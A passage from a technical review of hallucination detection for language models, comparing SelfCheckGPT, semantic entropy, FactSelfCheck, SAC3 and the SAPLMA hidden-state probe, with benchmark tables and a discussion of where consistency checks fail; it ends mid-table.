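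| Score | All non-factual sentences (AUC-PR) | Entirely wrong sentences in the other 206 passages (AUC-PR) | Whole passages (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 72.96 | 29.72 | – |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, average | 83.21 | 38.89 | 57.04 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, least likely token | 87.51 | 35.88 | 57.83 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 81.96 | 45.96 | 58.18 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 84.26 | 40.06 | 61.07 |
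| SelfCheckGPT, rarest token | 85.63 | 41.04 | 64.71 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 92.50 | 45.17 | 74.14 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt | 93.42 | 53.19 | 78.32 |

Chance gives an AUC-PR of 72.96, so the prompt version's 93.42 covers about three quarters of the distance from chance to a perfect score. The best token-probability score covers a little over half. Only the NLI and prompt versions outperformed that token-probability score at finding non-factual sentences. All five SelfCheckGPT versions outperformed it at ranking whole passages, although BERTScore's lead was negligible.

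The middle column is closer to a user's task of finding the invented sentence in a partly correct answer. Here the prompt version scores only a third of the way from chance to perfect. Part of the drop comes from the labels, because this test penalises a detector for ranking a partly wrong sentence above an entirely wrong one. Even so, a large share of the success in the first column must come from recognising subjects about whom GPT-3 had very little information.

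Manakul and colleagues also replaced the samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. With the prompt version, the correlation on whole passages rose from 78.32 to 85.90, and the AUC-PR for the worst sentences (the middle column) rose from 53.19 to 65.26. The score for finding non-factual sentences of any kind barely changed, from 93.42 to 93.59. When a good source is available, checking against it is better than sampling, particularly for locating the worst sentences.

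These results come from one long-surpassed model writing one kind of text, biographies. Biographies suit the method because they contain many names, dates and places, which vary visibly between samples when the model invents them. The test contains no short answers, reasoning or answers written from a supplied document. Its share of false sentences is also far higher than users of a current model would normally see, so the method's precision on this test would not carry over to current use.

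How well SelfCheckGPT works depends on the data. In *FactSelfCheck*, Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) ran the prompt and NLI versions on the same biographies and on their own dataset, FavaMultiSamples, which contains answers to knowledge questions from various fields, with human labels for each sentence. On the biographies, the prompt version reached an AUC-PR of 93.60 with the newer Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the checker, practically the same as before. On FavaMultiSamples, where chance is 21.70, the prompt version reached 46.91 and the NLI version 32.58, about a third and a seventh of the way from chance to a perfect score. The two versions had scored almost equally on the biographies, so someone who chose NLI based on that test would have lost more than half of the prompt version's improvement over chance on FavaMultiSamples.

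### Semantic entropy

A sampling method can also score a question without choosing one answer to check. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues measured how much the samples vary in meaning. They aimed to detect a narrower class of errors they call *confabulations*, which are answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so that a different random seed would have produced a different answer. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

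The method draws ten answers at temperature 1 and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" form one group when the question asks for the capital of France. The algorithm compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if it matches none. If $p_c$ is the share of the samples in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

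$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose a model is asked "When did Google begin?" five times and answers 1998 three times, 1996 once and 2001 once. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). Five answers with the same meaning would give 0, and five with different meanings would give 1.61.

This is the *discrete* version, which needs only the text. The standard version also uses token probabilities to estimate how likely each group is. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform similarly.

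Semantic entropy depends only on the question and the model, so it gives every answer to a question the same score, while SelfCheckGPT scores each answer separately. With the same five samples, its prompt version would give a main answer of 1998 a score of 0.4, because two samples disagree with it, and a main answer of 2001 a score of 0.8, because four do. This difference between the methods rarely matters when the main answer is generated at a temperature near 0, because that answer is usually in the largest group. It can matter a good deal if users see an answer generated at a higher temperature.

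Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions and six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the questions come with passages, which they withheld because the models made too few errors when given them. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping the answers by meaning. Showing the model its own alternative answers and asking whether the main one was true gave 0.698, and a classifier trained on the final hidden state gave 0.687. The gain of about 0.1 from grouping supports the idea that variation in wording mostly adds noise.

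Grouping also introduces errors. When samples for one question gave the launch of a television service as "1998" and "1 October 1998", the algorithm put them in separate groups because a year doesn't entail a full date. The model was therefore counted as uncertain, although none of its answers conflicted.

Newer models have given weaker results. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested the discrete version on several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with seven sets of questions and tasks. On GPT-5.4 its AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 and was no better than chance on four of the seven sets. Part of the failure comes from their implementation, which groups answers by the similarity of their vectors instead of by entailment. A score computed from the same similarities without grouping reached 0.75 on summaries of financial texts and 0.77 on reading handwritten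 cheques, where the grouped version scored 0.49 and 0.50. The samples in those two tasks did differ, but the grouping merged them. On questions about finance and law and on SQuAD, however, even the ungrouped score stayed below 0.55. Each set has at most 200 labelled examples, so minor differences between scores mean little.

Farquhar and colleagues had to change the procedure for long answers, because sampled biographies can differ for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. One may describe the subject's family and another her profession. They had a language model break each biography into factual claims and write, for each claim, six questions it might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and they computed the entropy over these answers together with the original claim. On 150 claims about 21 people, 45 of them false, this worked better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each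 claim was likely to be true. It took 2,700 extra answers, or about 130 per biography. Researchers have trained probes to estimate semantic entropy from a hidden state partly to avoid the computation that sampling requires.

### Checking single facts

Sentence scores are hard to interpret when a sentence contains several claims. "She was born in Leiden and studied chemistry in Delft" may be half right, and a score of 0.7 doesn't show which half to doubt. Manakul and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, and Sawczyn and colleagues' FactSelfCheck addresses it by scoring individual facts.

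FactSelfCheck represents a fact as a triple of two entities and a relation, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). A language model first lists the entities and relations in the main answer and then extracts the triples from each of its sentences. There are three ways to check a triple against the samples. The simplest extracts triples from every sample too, and counts how many samples contain exactly the same one:

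$$H(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{samples whose triples include } f}{\text{all samples}}$$

If 5 of 20 samples contain the triple, its score is 0.75. Exact matching fails when two samples express the same relation differently, so the extraction prompt includes the entities and relations already found in the main answer. A second variant uses a language model to judge whether the sample's triples support the fact, which allows for differences in wording. The third skips extraction from the samples and has the model judge whether the sample's text supports the fact, as SelfCheckGPT's prompt version does for a sentence. Sawczyn and colleagues score a sentence by taking either the mean or the maximum of its facts' scores. The maximum worked better in nearly every comparison, as expected, since a single false fact makes a sentence false.

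On the GPT-3 biographies, FactSelfCheck's text variant reached a sentence-level AUC-PR of 92.45, slightly below the 93.60 of SelfCheckGPT's prompt version. On FavaMultiSamples, FactSelfCheck's exact-matching variant scored 48.52 and its text variant 42.80, compared with 46.91 for SelfCheckGPT. There is therefore little reason to adopt FactSelfCheck for sentence scores alone, and its best variant depends on the data.

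FactSelfCheck's advantage is in locating the error. Sawczyn and colleagues had GPT-4o label 5,488 facts from the biographies by checking them against the Wikipedia text. On these labels, FactSelfCheck's text variant reached an AUC-PR of 93.41, compared with 86.18 for giving each fact the average SelfCheckGPT score of the sentences that contain it, and 65.79 for chance. The comparison favours FactSelfCheck because SelfCheckGPT was not designed to separate facts within a sentence, but being able to separate them is also FactSelfCheck's practical benefit.

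Sawczyn and colleagues then tested whether flagging individual facts rather than whole sentences helps a model correct an answer. GPT-4o rewrote each biography with no further help, with a list of sentences flagged by SelfCheckGPT, and with a list of facts flagged by FactSelfCheck. The share of factual sentences afterwards was 23%, 25% and 31% respectively. The team describes the last result as a 35.5% increase over the first, a difference of eight percentage points. Even with the flagged facts, 64% of sentences were still non-factual. The list of suspect facts didn't include corrections, and GPT-4o had no source to consult. The detection thresholds were also chosen on the same biographies, which makes both detectors look better than they would on new ones.

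The extra detail requires more computation. Each biography contains about 23 extracted facts but only eight sentences, so with 20 samples the text variant makes about 460 checks per biography, compared with 160 for SelfCheckGPT's prompt version. The text variant also has to extract the facts.

### Choosing the samples, temperature, comparison model and unit

With yes-or-no replies, a SelfCheckGPT score is a proportion, so its random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. If half of all possible samples would support a claim, the standard error of its score is 0.25 with 4 samples and 0.11 with 20. Averaging over sentences can hide much of this error. In the original test, the prompt version's correlation on whole passages rose only from 76.47 with 4 samples to 78.32 with 20. The n-gram version needed the most samples before its performance levelled off,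 because it has to estimate token frequencies from them. Pawar and colleagues tried 3 to 20 samples and found that ten gave the highest average AUROC over six sets of text questions, although the best number differed from set to set.

The value of semantic entropy depends on the number of samples. According to *SENECA* (2026), a paper on estimating entropy from few observations, most applications use only about ten. Meanings that do not appear among those ten contribute nothing, so the estimate tends to be too low. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found this underestimation in the discrete version at the usual sample sizes. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), where models wrote formal specifications for programs, the mean entropy rose from 1.44 bits with 5 samples to 2.84 with 30 and 3.17 with 50. A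 threshold chosen with one number of samples should therefore not be used with another.

The number of samples can vary between questions as long as the estimator allows for the difference. The method in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) updates its estimate of the entropy with each new sample and stops once the estimate is good enough, which saves samples on questions where that happens early.

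*Temperature.* Samples are usually drawn at temperature 1, as both Manakul and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues did, but no setting works best everywhere. For classifiers that combine sampling with token probabilities, Pawar and colleagues found that the AUROC on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, fell from 0.70 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.46 at 1.2. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it rose from 0.63 to 0.71 over the same range. A higher temperature can expose doubt, but it also makes the model vary answers that it mostly gets right, so the temperature should be chosen using the validation answers. The main answer should be the text that the user will see. If a product generates its answers at temperature 0.7, a score for a different answer generated at 0 may not apply to them.

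The prompt version of SelfCheckGPT needs a fairly capable model as its checker. Manakul and colleagues found that a smaller GPT-3 model and LLaMA both failed at the task. The full GPT-3 could check its own text, but ChatGPT did slightly better with four samples (a correlation of 76.47 against 73.11). The two gave the same reply in 82% of 7,632 comparisons, so in nearly one in five the verdict depended on which model did the checking. In 2023, checking all sentences against 20 samples would have cost about $20 with ChatGPT and $200 with GPT-3.

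An NLI classifier avoids these calls, and Manakul and colleagues thought it might be the most practical option. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) uses it as a baseline for the same reason, its balance of performance and efficiency. Its result on FavaMultiSamples was weak, so it is worth comparing with the prompt version on a few hundred labelled answers before relying on it. That comparison should include cases where a sample leaves the claim out and cases where one answer is merely more precise than another, because comparison models differ most on these.

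A short factual answer can be compared with the samples as a whole, while a longer one can be split into sentences or single claims. Bouchard and colleagues tested both units across several models and question sets, and scoring claims generally gave better results. They also found that checking each claim directly against the full samples did as well as or better than more complicated schemes, such as turning claims into questions. Splitting an answer into claims requires another language model, whose mistakes carry over into the scores. Each claim must also make sense on its own. The prompt version shows the checker one sentence and one sample, so a sentence such as "She moved there two years later" lacks the place and date the checker needs. Rewriting it as "She moved to Delft in 1931" makes it possible to check, provided the rewriting model gets the place and date right.

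## Where consistency checks fail

A consistency check can give a false answer a low hallucination score, usually because the model repeats the error in every sample. It can also give a true answer a high score, either because the samples differ for harmless reasons or because the comparison model classifies matching answers as inconsistent. Most fixes address only one of these causes.

### The same falsehood in every sample

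Suppose a model has learnt the popular misconception that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye. When someone asks about it, the main answer is "Yes, the Great Wall is visible from the Moon", and five further samples all make the same claim in different words. SelfCheckGPT's comparison model classifies every sample as supporting the sentence, so the score is (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0. Semantic entropy is also 0, because the samples form a single group. A true answer that the model repeated as consistently would get the same scores.

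Drawing more samples doesn't help when the model puts nearly all its probability on a wrong answer. If it gives that answer 97% of the time, the chance that five samples all repeat it is 0.97⁵, or 86%. With hundreds of samples, the inconsistency score (the share of samples that disagree with the answer) would settle near 0.03, which is lower than the score of many true answers.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these mistakes self-consistent errors. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if all 15 samples at temperature 0.5 had the same meaning as the answer at temperature 0. Fewer errors would qualify at temperature 1. Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A larger share of their errors is therefore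 the kind that sampling misses.

On four models with 7 to 12 or 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers varied between samples, and 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. The low figures follow almost directly from the definition. If a share $s$ of false answers and a share $c$ of correct answers have a score of exactly 0, the highest possible AUROC is

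$$1 - s + \frac{sc}{2}$$

because a false answer with a score of 0 can at best tie with a correct one. If every false answer scores 0, the limit is $c/2$, which is never above 0.5. The results for other signals are more informative, since the definition doesn't force them. Average token probability reached only 0.46 to 0.63 on self-consistent errors, and asking the model whether its own answer was true reached 0.53 to 0.75.

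The formula also limits how well a check can perform on a set of labelled answers. If 30% of the false answers and 80% of the correct ones score 0, the AUROC can't exceed 0.82, and no threshold can catch more than 70% of the false answers without flagging every answer.

In long answers, one error can make the next more consistent across samples. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined runs of unsupported claims in answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims in a run than on the first, and there were nearly four times as many later claims as first ones. Chakrabarti attributes the drop to the model treating its earlier error as a premise. A detector that samples continuations of the existing text would have the same problem, because that text contains the error. SelfCheckGPT samples new answers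 from the prompt, so it avoids this problem unless those answers make the same first error.

### Rephrasing the question and asking a second model

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) varies both the question and the model to expose repeated errors. In one example, ChatGPT kept answering that 3691 is not a prime number, although it is. It answered correctly when asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one.

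SAC3 first has a language model write ten rephrasings of the question and discards any whose meaning has changed. The model under test answers each rephrasing. A different model, the *verifier*, answers both the original question and the rephrasings. A comparison model then judges whether each new question and answer, taken as a pair, means the same as the original pair. Comparing the answers alone would not work, because "No" to "Is 3691 prime?" agrees with "Yes" to "Does 3691 have other factors?" Agreement counts as 0 and disagreement as 1, and the averages combine into

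$$S = S_Q + \lambda(S_M + S_{QM})$$

$S_Q$ covers the tested model's answers to the rephrasings, $S_M$ covers the verifier's answers to the original question, and $S_{QM}$ covers the verifier's answers to the rephrasings. The weight $\lambda$ reflects how much the user trusts the verifier. At the default $\lambda = 1$, the total ranges from 0 to 3, so it needs its own threshold.

The table gives AUROC for answers attributed to GPT-3.5, with Guanaco-33B, an open model from 2023, as the verifier. The "verifier" column combines $S_M$ and $S_{QM}$.

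| Questions | Plain resampling | Rephrasings | Verifier | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 0.659 | 0.994 | – | – |
| US senators | 0.561 | 0.997 | – | – |
| HotpotQA | 0.742 | 0.813 | 0.880 | 0.870 |
| NQ-Open | 0.705 | 0.772 | 0.727 | 0.772 |

The near-perfect results in the first two rows are weak evidence. Every number in the first set is prime, and the false answers, which Zhang and colleagues wrote themselves, are all "No". A model that called every number prime would therefore produce a perfect AUROC without doing any arithmetic. The senator questions have the same flaw, because the true answer is always "No".

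The other two sets each contain 250 questions with real GPT-3.5 answers labeled by humans. Rephrasing raised AUROC by about 0.07 on both, with similar gains when GPT-4 was the model under test. The verifier helped on HotpotQA but not on NQ-Open. A weak verifier can do harm. Falcon-7B alone detected only 21% of the false senator answers, partly because it declined to answer many questions.

If plain resampling takes ten answers, full SAC3 takes ten from the tested model and about twenty from the verifier, plus the rephrasing and the comparisons. The gains flatten after five rephrasings, and Zhang and colleagues suggest using two to four. Sometimes comparing the samples more closely takes less computation. ChatGPT's samples wrongly agreed that 3691 is not prime, but two gave its divisors as 7 and 13 and another gave 7 and 19. Comparing the divisors separately would have exposed the error without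 a second model.

SAC3 can't detect an error that the model repeats for every rephrasing of the question and that the verifier shares. Suppose the model claims that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. If it denies this in four of ten rephrasings, $S_Q$ rises from 0 to 0.4. But if the model and the verifier both learnt the misconception from similar texts, the score may stay at 0.

How often two models share an error is uncertain. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) suggests that models overlap more. It compared 50 outputs from each of 25 models on open-ended prompts, and the 50 most similar outputs for a prompt came from about eight different models on average. Paraphrased prompts also produced word-for-word overlaps. Schaeffer, Miranda and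 colleagues (2026) reply in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity comes simply from answering the same prompt, though some remains after allowing for that. The prompts in this dispute include requests such as writing a metaphor about time, so Tan and colleagues' figure is more relevant to factual errors. It still doesn't mean that two models' errors are independent, least of all on popular misconceptions.

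Tan and colleagues' own method runs the finished answer through a second model, the verifier, only once. They train a probe on the verifier's hidden state and combine its result with that of a probe on the original model. On self-consistent errors, this raised the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.08 over the original probe when training and test questions came from the same set. The method requires labelled answers and access to the verifier's hidden states, and self-consistent errors remained harder to detect than errors that vary between samples.

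### Certain and wrong despite knowing the answer

A model can also repeat a false answer to a question that it answers correctly in another context. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly once at temperature 0 and five times at 0.5. They then put these questions into two longer prompts, neither of which changes the correct answer. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, students called Alice and Bob take a test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes.

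Some answers became wrong anyway, and for 10% to 40% of these errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. This held for all three measures of certainty: token probability, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. With the school-project prompt, Mistral-7B gave wrong answers to 691 of 19,607 TriviaQA questions that it had answered correctly before. About a fifth of those errors were above the threshold on token probability, or roughly 0.7% of the questions.

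Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, assigned higher probabilities to their errors. About 20% of the original Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. When Simhi and colleagues used uncertainty to filter out errors, counting distinct sampled answers missed more errors than the two scores based on token probabilities.

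The labels probably inflate these figures somewhat. In at least two of the six examples printed in the paper, a defensible answer is counted as an error. One model answered "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, but the reference answer was "biodiversity". Another named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*. She played the role in the 2018 series, but the reference answer is June Lockhart, who played it in the 1960s.

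A practitioner can find this failure by asking the model the same labelled questions twice, once alone and once inside the product's full prompt. The warning sign is a question that the model answers correctly alone, but wrongly and with a low score inside the full prompt. The natural fix is to sample answers to the bare question as well. Simhi and colleagues didn't test this, but their data give some reason to expect it to work. When they measured certainty by token probability, only 18% to 36% of the confident errors found under either prompt occurred under both. This overlap was well above chance, but most of the confident errors depended on the prompt. The fix requires a second set of samples and a step that extracts the question from the conversation, and it doesn't catch misconceptions that the model repeats in any context.

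### Several acceptable answers

The *Lost in Space* question can also cause a false alarm. Suppose the main answer is June Lockhart, three samples agree and two name Molly Parker. The SelfCheckGPT score is 0.4, although every answer is acceptable because the question could refer to more than one series. Other questions are deliberately open, such as a request to name a city in France, and a model that knows more French cities may give more varied samples.

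Benchmarks can hide these false alarms. If the reference lists only June Lockhart, the benchmark marks Molly Parker as wrong and counts flagging that answer as catching an error. People therefore find the problem mainly when they review the flagged answers and see that some are correct. Reviewers should count alarms on questions with several right answers separately, because raising the threshold to reduce them would also miss more real errors on other questions.

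For open questions, a score that counts only contradictions avoids many of these alarms, but it misses invented details that the other samples leave out. It wouldn't help with *Lost in Space*, because a comparison model may well treat two different actresses in one role as a contradiction. Rewriting the question to name the series is a better fix there, but it takes another model call and may choose a meaning the user didn't intend. SAC3's rephrasings carry a similar risk if they resolve the ambiguity in different ways. None of these changes helps detect a falsehood that every sample repeats.

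False alarms also occur when the question is clear. Zhang and colleagues give an example where ChatGPT answered a question about senators correctly at temperature 0 but gave several wrong answers at a higher temperature. The check would have flagged the correct answer because the samples disagreed with it. Such cases are one more reason to choose the temperature using validation answers.

### Errors in the comparison

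Long answers rarely meet semantic entropy's condition of mutual entailment, even when they agree on the point at issue. In an example from Liu (2026), *The Alignment Tax*, ten answers about eating watermelon seeds all conveyed, in different words, that the seeds pass harmlessly through the body. If two such answers also add different details, neither entails the other. On 30 questions for which a vector-based method had put all the answers in one group, an NLI model found mutual entailment in only 19% of pairs.

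A bigger NLI model didn't solve the problem. Liu tried versions with 70 million to 435 million parameters, and the AUROC stayed between 0.50 and 0.51. SelfCheckGPT is less exposed to this error because the sample only has to support the sentence, not the reverse. Semantic entropy can use a language model instead of an NLI model to judge whether two texts give the same answer to the question. This takes more computation and doesn't help when all the answers are wrong in the same way.

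Mathematics is harder still for NLI models. Two correct solutions may share almost no intermediate steps, and an incorrect solution may differ from a correct one by a single digit. In *SelfCheckAgent* (a framework also known as SelfCheck-Eval), Muhammed, Rabby and Auer (2025) tested SelfCheckGPT on 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. They had GPT-4o produce five solutions to each problem, picked one at random to check, and labelled it by comparing it with a human solution. The table compares their AUC-PR results for SelfCheckGPT with those for the GPT-3 biographies.

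| Task | Chance | NLI version | Prompt version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding non-factual sentences in biographies | 73.0 | 92.5 | 93.4 |
| Finding wrong mathematics answers | 86.3 | 87.6 | 95.7 |
| Finding accurate sentences in biographies | 27.0 | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| Finding correct mathematics answers | 13.7 | 17.5 | 57.0 |

The figure of 87.6 is unimpressive because 861 of the 998 solutions were at least partly wrong. The NLI version did little better than chance at finding either wrong or correct answers. The prompt version, with GPT-3.5 as the checker, kept most of its advantage over chance, so the samples did contain useful information, and much of the NLI version's failure came from its method of comparison. Even so, the prompt version's scores correlated much less with the human labels than they had on the biographies (0.30 versus 0.78). Muhammed and colleagues' own comparison methods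 did about as well as the prompt version.

For problems with a numerical answer, the simplest fix is to extract the final number from each solution and compare the numbers. This takes little computation, but it misses faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number, and wrong numbers that recur across samples. Reasoning models, which write long working before they answer, need a similar restriction. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) applies SelfCheckGPT's NLI version and other sampling baselines only to the final answers, because grouping by meaning and measuring vector similarity typically fail on long reasoning.

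A practitioner can find the comparison model's errors by reading pairs of samples alongside its verdicts. Fifty pairs containing numbers, dates or long explanations should be enough to show whether mistakes are common.

### Do newer models' samples vary too little?

Consistency checks depend on wrong answers varying between samples, and some forms of training reduce that variation. Liu drew ten samples per question at temperature 1 for 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and measured how often all ten fell into one group. For Qwen3-14B, all ten did so on 1% of questions before instruction tuning and preference training, and on 28.5% afterwards. The average number of groups per question fell from 9.3 to 3.6.

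Other models changed much less. The rate was 5.5% for the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B and 1.0% for Mistral-7B. In one series of models with the same starting point, the rate rose from 0% to 1.5% after training on example answers, and to 4.0% after training on human or automated preferences between answers. It reached only 0.5% in another series, whose last stage also included reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This suggests that reasoning-style training need not make samples uniform, but the result comes from one model with 8 billion parameters.

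The exact rates are doubtful. Liu groups two answers if the overlap between their pairs of adjacent characters reaches a threshold, and reports that the share of questions whose answers all fall into one group rises from 28% to 55% as the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The share should fall, because a stricter threshold can only split groups. Comparisons between models at the same threshold are probably safer, but the rate also depends on the limit on answer length. In a test on 50 questions, the rate for Qwen3-14B fell from 32% with a limit of 40 tokens to 8% with a limit of 200.

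Low variation also isn't a fault in itself, because samples should agree when the model knows the answer. The untrained model's nine groups per question would have caused many false alarms. Liu's comparison of Qwen3-14B before and after training measures how much the answers vary and doesn't test detection. Liu does report an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for semantic entropy on questions where all ten samples agree, but that is true by definition, since every such question gets the same score. Across all 790 TruthfulQA questions, detection was poor with all four methods, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.55 for two versions of semantic entropy, 0.59 for a simplified SelfCheckGPT and 0.60 for average token entropy, which needs only one answer.

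So newer training can weaken consistency checks, but the effect depends on the model and the questions. Pawar and colleagues' weak results with GPT-5.4 fit this account but don't confirm it, because their grouping method merged answers that differed. Anyone considering a consistency check can draw ten samples for each of a few hundred of their own prompts and count how often all ten agree in meaning, which needs no labels. If the rate is high, labelling some of the unanimous answers will show whether the model is usually right or confidently wrong.

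Making the model vary its answers more is a doubtful remedy. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting can reliably make answers more diverse, and in Liu's tests a higher temperature reduced the number of unanimous questions, though 38% remained unanimous even at 1.5. But a prompt that asks for different answers may change correct ones too, in which case the check would miss fewer errors but flag more correct answers. Token entropy needs no extra samples if the provider returns token probabilities, but its AUROC on Liu's unanimous questions was only 0.60.

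## Training a classifier on one hidden layer: SAPLMA

A probe uses hidden states instead of comparing samples, so it might detect a falsehood that the model repeats every time. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built such a probe, SAPLMA ("Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations"), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*.

Some later descriptions of SAPLMA are unreliable. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) expands the name as "Self-Awareness Probe for Large Model Activations" and describes a version that averages the activations of all tokens. The original uses only the activations at the last word of a statement, so anyone who follows the 2026 description will build a different detector.

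Azaria and Mitchell argue that a model needs some representation of whether a sentence is true in order to predict what comes next. Text that follows "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to call this an old misconception, while text that follows "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to other planets. The hidden state may therefore indicate that a sentence is false even when the model has just generated it.

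A model can generate a false sentence because it cannot take back a token. "Pluto is the smallest" is a natural opening, since Pluto used to count as the smallest planet, but few true endings can follow it. GPT-4 completed the sentence with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. If every sample starts the same way, they may all contain the same error.

### The statements and the network

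To train the probe, Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They built the statements for the first five topics from tables of properties. A true statement combines an item with its own property ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1"), and a false one takes the value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts and their opposites. Two people checked these, and the team removed 48 that either questioned.

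The language model reads each statement, and the detector keeps the last token's hidden state $h$ at one chosen layer. In both models that Azaria and Mitchell tested, Meta's OPT-6.7B and Llama-2-7B, this is a vector of 4,096 numbers. A small network with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units turns it into a probability $p$ that the statement is true:

$$a_1 = \text{ReLU}(W_1h+b_1), \quad a_2 = \text{ReLU}(W_2a_1+b_2), \quad a_3 = \text{ReLU}(W_3a_2+b_3)$$

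$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a_3 + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Since a high $p$ means "probably true", the hallucination score is $1-p$.

Suppose the hidden state has only three numbers, (0.8, −0.5, 1.2), and the network has a single layer of two units. The first unit has the weights (1, −1, 0.5) and no bias, so it computes 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.9. The second has the weights (−1, 1, 0.5) and a bias of 0.1, so it computes −0.8 − 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.6, which ReLU turns into 0. If the output unit has the weights 1 and −2 and a bias of −0.9, it computes 1.9 − 0 − 0.9 = 1.0. The sigmoid of 1.0 is 0.73, so the hallucination score is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27.

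SAPLMA's classifier has about 1.09 million weights, less than 0.02% as many as OPT-6.7B, and adds almost no computation to generating an answer. Azaria and Mitchell trained it for five epochs, or passes through the training data, without tuning its settings. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, repeated this with each topic as the test set, and averaged three runs with different starting weights. A classifier tested on cities had therefore seen no labelled statements about cities, so it could not succeed by memorising which city belongs to which country.

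### Accuracy on written statements

The table gives the average accuracy over the six topics. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Layer (of 32) | OPT-6.7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.2% | 83.0% |
| 20 | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| 24 | 68.9% | 76.2% |
| 28 | 65.1% | 73.2% |
| 32 (last) | 64.5% | 71.1% |

Azaria and Mitchell used the test results to identify the best layer of each model. The headline results of 71% and 83% are for those layers, so they are slightly optimistic.

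To test whether the wording of the statements gives the labels away, Azaria and Mitchell trained the same network on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model. It reached only 54% accuracy. They also tested whether OPT-6.7B could classify the statements without a probe. When asked directly, it never exceeded 52%. With three or five labelled examples from the same topic in the prompt, it reached 54%. Comparing the probability of a statement after "It is true that" and after "It is false that" gave 56%. The probe therefore extracted information that OPT-6.7B did not express when asked. The prompting baselines cover only OPT-6.7B, however, so they don't show how large the gap between probing and prompting would be for Llama-2-7B.

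The classifier's accuracy varied by topic. With Llama-2-7B's 16th layer, it was 92% on cities and 69% on chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell conjecture that the training texts contain more about cities than about elements, but they didn't test this.

The probe for OPT-6.7B's 20th layer reached 86% accuracy on the topics used for training and 71% on new ones, so part of what it learnt evidently applied only to the training topics. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels, training accuracy fell to 62.5%, and they concluded that the network lacks the capacity to memorise the data completely. The short training is a more likely explanation, because the network has over a million weights and there were only about 5,000 training statements. The result on new topics is better evidence than the shuffling test that the probe found a general pattern.

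They also compared the probe's output with the probability of whole sentences. OPT-6.7B gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", which is longer and less common. The probe gave the first sentence 0.03 and the second 0.62.

### Sentences that the model generated itself

A hallucination detector has to judge the model's own sentences, which differ from statements built from a table. Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT-6.7B a true statement, let it generate the next sentence at temperature 0, and kept 245 sentences that made factual claims. Three people checked them on the web and found 48.6% to be true. The probes' training data covered all six topics and included no generated sentences.

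The table compares results at the usual threshold of $p = 0.5$ with results at a threshold chosen on 30% of the generated sentences. The last column covers the other 70%.

| Layer | AUROC | Accuracy at 0.5 | Chosen threshold (average) | Accuracy at chosen threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
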